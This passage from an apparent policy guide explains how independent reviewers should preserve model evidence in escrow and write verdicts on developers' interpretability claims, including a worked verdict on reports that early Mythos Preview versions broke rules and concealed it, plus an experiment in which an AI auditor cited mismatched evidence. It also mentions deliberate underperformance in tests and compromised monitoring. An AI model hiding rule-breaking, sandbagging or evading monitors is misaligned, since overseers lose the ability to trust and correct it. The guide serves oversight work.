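A deposit could easily omit the investigator and judge models. If the developer retires the version of Claude that graded the transcripts, nobody can rerun the grading exactly, even if everything else was deposited. On the day of the deposit, a neutral party should try to reproduce at least one published result using only the deposited files. If the attempt fails because something is missing, the staff who can supply it will still be available.

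Security would be a greater difficulty than storage. Ten snapshots of a model with a trillion two-byte parameters would take up 20 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, though the activations for training dictionaries could need much more space. Security is a far bigger problem here than for voting machines, because stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself, while someone who steals voting software still has to find a way to tamper with an election.

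The developer could encrypt the deposit and divide the key between the escrow company and a regulator, so that neither could open it alone. Reviewers could then examine the model inside a secure enclave instead of taking a copy. The developer shouldn't hold an essential part of the key, because it could then block reviewers' access.

The parties should agree in advance on when the deposit may be opened. Based on California's rules, these occasions could include an investigation after an incident or a check that the public service runs the approved model. The parties should also allow it to be opened if the developer refuses to supply promised evidence. As in North Carolina, the developer's chief executive could swear that the deposited model is the one in use. That would give the developer a reason to keep the deposit up to date, but the reviewer would still have to test whether the statement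 was true.

The deposit should also be kept after the model is retired. Contag and colleagues could examine engine software from as early as 2009 because copies had survived. Anthropic found no feature for grader awareness in Mythos Preview with its SAE, possibly because the SAE was too small. A reviewer with a better SAE could look again in a few years, but only if somebody had kept the same snapshot and transcripts.

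## Writing the verdict

Even with a complete escrow deposit, a reviewer usually has the time and access to check only part of a claim. Readers who see the word "independent" may assume that somebody has checked all of it, so the reviewer must state in the verdict which parts they tested and how.

The reviewer must often first work out exactly what the developer is claiming. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. For interpretability claims, that connection is usually the weak point. A developer who shows that a feature labelled "deception" was active still needs an argument that the model was deceiving someone.

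### What every verdict needs

- The exact sub-claim, in words precise enough that it could turn out to be false.
- The model version, with a hash of the weights if there is one, and any hidden instructions and safeguards that were in place.
- Who ran each test, who chose the cases, and what ties those people have to the developer.
- The material the reviewer saw, the material the developer refused, and the material nobody requested.
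- The result of each null baseline, or a statement that nobody ran one.
- Who could redact the verdict, whether they did, and which conclusions depend on the missing text.
- The result that would have counted against the sub-claim, and whether the reviewer wrote it down before the test.

METR (2026) opens its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with several of these items. It says that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. It then lists what OpenAI provided, including API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. The list doesn't mention activations, so readers shouldn't take the evaluation as a check of the model's internals.

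The verdict needs to describe the reviewer's ties to the developer in more detail than a general statement of independence. Transluce plans to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, a checklist from a network of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the checklist's employment rule misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also argues that the checklist can't stop an evaluator from softening a finding in the hope of being invited back. A reviewer can disclose the jobs, consulting and offers anyway. The hope of future access is harder to deal with, but the verdict can at least state whether the reviewer and the developer are discussing further work.

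The AI Evaluator Forum also published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to fail that condition. The letter also calls for evaluators to be free to report disagreements with one another or with the company's employees, so a verdict should include any dissent.

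Redactions will probably remain a point of conflict. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they worry about trade secrets. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. That arrangement can produce a sound public report, but readers need to know about it.

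Brundage and colleagues think auditors should, like financial auditors, draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without an adequate reason. If the developer has a good security reason, that inference would be unfair, but the sub-claim is still untested.

When a reviewer finds nothing, the verdict should give the size of the search, because "We found no cover-ups" could describe 20 sessions or 20,000. It should also state the highest rate of cover-ups that the search can't rule out.

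### An experiment on internal evidence in audit reports

Citing internal evidence can make a report look better supported than it is. Yoo measured this by giving the same AI auditor different evidence about the same cases (*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, workshop paper, July 2026).

The 60 cases were passages from AI laws and other policy documents. The auditor, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, had to identify the issues in each passage, such as who had to do what, and cite evidence for its findings. It wrote a report on each passage under ten conditions, which made 600 reports:

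- One condition provided only the passage.
- One added "surface" evidence, meaning key sentences that a program had picked out by counting words such as "risk" and "compliance".
- Five added the output of a single interpretability method applied to Gemma 2 2B as it read the passage. These were SAE features with reviewed labels, SAE features with raw labels, the logit lens, steering, and plain-language guesses about what the activations meant.
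- One combined four of those kinds of internal evidence, leaving out the raw labels.
- A hybrid condition added the surface evidence to the combined package.
- A shuffled condition supplied the combined package from a different case, without telling the auditor.

Human reviewers wrote reference answers before seeing any reports. They then scored all 240 reports from four of the conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. Grounding measures how well a report ties its main claims to the text of the passage. Misuse measures whether a report over-reads internal evidence, cites too much of it or relies on irrelevant items, so a lower score is better.

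| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Combined internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled internal | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor averaged 10.13 citations per report with the combined internal evidence and 3.87 with surface evidence. Part of the increase came from having more to cite, since the combined package had about 20 items and the surface package about three. Despite the extra citations, correctness hardly changed and grounding fell in 53 of the 60 cases.

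The shuffled condition is more worrying. The auditor still averaged 9.65 citations per report, and 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 on both correctness and misuse. In one report, the auditor correctly found a duty of confidentiality in a Chinese regulation but cited evidence about transparency from another case. The auditor could get the passage right by reading it, so a correct conclusion didn't show that the internal evidence had helped. The auditor warned that its evidence was weak in only 3 of the 39 reports.

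The auditor cited 93% of the available SAE entries when they belonged to the case and 96% when they didn't. It seems to have cited entries because their labels were readable, whether or not they were relevant.

Reports based on surface evidence had no internal evidence to misuse, so their misuse score of 1.00 was almost guaranteed. Every shuffled report received a misuse score of 5, so the 39 are the shuffled reports that were mostly right about the passage. Small differences in correctness mean little, because two reviewers gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time in a check on 20 cases.

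The hybrid reports were the most useful, perhaps because the surface evidence kept the auditor's attention on the passage. But the hybrid package was also the largest, and Yoo doesn't treat the result as proof of that explanation.

Yoo also ran a causal test on Gemma, and the write-up is a good example of how to report a null baseline. Yoo replaced activations at chosen places in the model and measured how far this restored a correct answer. To pass, a place had to beat the 95th percentile of randomly chosen places by more than 0.05, and the lower end of its margin of error had to exceed the random average. Two layers passed on questions about how binding a rule was, but none passed when Yoo reworded the prompt. No layer passed on questions about who had authority. Yoo reports the failures next to the passes, so readers can see how narrow the finding is.

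Both models were small, and a stronger auditor might have noticed the mismatched evidence. Yoo didn't test whether people would be fooled. The policy passages also contained the answers, but a safety reviewer may have no such text to check a claim against. So the drop in grounding may not carry over to safety reports.

A reviewer can run a shuffled control before publishing the verdict. They could give whoever interprets the feature readouts ten transcripts with the correct readouts and ten with readouts from other transcripts, without revealing which are which. If the interpreter is equally confident about both sets, the reviewer shouldn't cite the readouts as support for the verdict.

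### Fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu defined "fragile assurance" in May 2026 as assurance where outsiders can't repeat the check, the evidence doesn't support the claim, or both.

Yoo released the code, prompts and evidence, so anyone can repeat the experiment, but each shuffled report is paired with evidence from another case, which can't support its conclusions. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's feature readings from Mythos Preview, even where its reasoning is sound, because they don't have the activations. A verdict should specify whether outsiders can't check the evidence or the evidence doesn't support the claim. More access would fix the first problem, while the second calls for a different experiment or a more modest claim.

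Seth and Sankarapu apply the idea to laws. They define an "audit gap" as the difference between the access a law's evidence assumes and the access outside evaluators can get. They judge that structured access could partly close the gap for the EU's rules on the most powerful general-purpose models, but California's SB-53 assumes access that independent evaluators don't yet have. They based these judgments on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, so the embedded pilots of late 2026 may have narrowed the gap at OpenAI and Anthropic.

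The same comparison works for a single sub-claim. If a developer claims that a feature causes cover-ups, a reviewer must change activations, or have someone else do it, to check the claim. A reviewer who had only API access should say so in the verdict and state that the check requires changing activations.

### Assurance levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

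| Level | Typical access and length | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions of a system, for weeks or a few months | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews, for months | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
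| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that extend to the hardware, by several independent teams | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors at AAL-1 don't get activations, so they can't rerun an interpretability analysis. At AAL-2 they can use some internals to investigate hard-to-detect behaviour, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests. Audits include comprehensive interpretability research only at AAL-3.

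The assurance level describes confidence in the conclusion, not the safety of the company. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The level also describes the audit as a whole, but a reviewer might have full access to one feature and rely on the developer's word for everything else. A verdict on an interpretability claim should therefore also state what access the reviewer had for each sub-claim.

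Brundage and colleagues also warn about "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about what they examined but wrong about the wider risk. An auditor might check the main public model while a riskier internal one goes unexamined, or a developer might change the safeguards after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. A conclusion about a feature should lapse when the developer retrains the model.

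### A model verdict on Mythos Preview

Suppose a reviewer has read Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview but has no other access. The verdict could begin like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Early versions that broke a rule and hid it "were aware their actions were deceptive" |
| Model versions | Several early versions; not the released model |
| Who ran the tests | Anthropic ran all of them; the reviewer ran none |
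| Material | The public system card; the reviewer requested nothing else, so Anthropic refused nothing |
| Null baselines | Anthropic reports no steering of features in the two cover-ups, so there are no steering controls for them |
| Redactions | Anthropic decided what to publish; the reviewer can't tell what it left out |
| What would count against the claim | The same features being just as active when the model takes similar steps openly and with permission; the reviewer chose this after reading the card |
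| Assurance level | Below AAL-1 |

The reviewer then gives each part of the claim one of four ratings. "Confirmed" means the reviewer checked it directly. "Consistent" means the developer's evidence fits the claim, but the reviewer couldn't rerun it. "Untested" means a suitable test exists, but nobody has reported running it. "Untestable" means no agreed test exists, whatever access the reviewer has.

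| Part | Rating | Reason | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bases the claim on early versions | Confirmed | The card states this | A correction from Anthropic |
| Features labelled as concealment or manipulation were active during the two cover-ups | Consistent | A second tool, applied to the same model, gave similar results | The activations and dictionary, so that the reviewer can repeat the reading |
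| The features show that the model regarded its actions as deceptive | Consistent, but weakly | In another episode, similar features were active while the second tool's text presented a workaround as legitimate | Tests on deceptive and authorised workarounds |
| The features contributed to the hiding | Untested | Anthropic doesn't report changing them in these cases | Suppressing them, with random features as controls |
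| The same findings hold for the released model | Untested | Anthropic doesn't report repeating the analysis on it | Repeating the analysis on the released weights |
| The model was aware in a sense that goes beyond representing and using the information | Untestable | Researchers have no agreed test for this | A definition that leads to a test |
| The released model has no hidden objective that could lead to cover-ups | Untestable | No known method can rule this out, and Anthropic doesn't claim it | A method that reliably finds such objectives |

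The only confirmed part concerns what the card contains. A reviewer who has only documents can't confirm anything about the model's internals, however careful the developer was. More access or further tests could change the ratings of all four parts marked "consistent" or "untested", but the untestable parts would stay untestable even if Anthropic gave the reviewer the weights.

The ratings shouldn't be averaged into an overall score, because a conclusion that depends on several parts is weaker than any of them. If three independent parts each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%.

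The verdict also needs a short version, since many people will read nothing else:

> Anthropic's published evidence is consistent with the claim that, in two cases, early versions of Mythos Preview recognised they were hiding rule-breaking. We have not tested this independently. The evidence does not show that the features caused the hiding or cover the released model.

"Independent review confirms that Claude knew it was lying" would overstate the result, because the reviewer found only that the evidence was consistent with that claim. It would be just as misleading to write "Independent review finds no deception in the released model", because the reviewer never looked for deception in that model.
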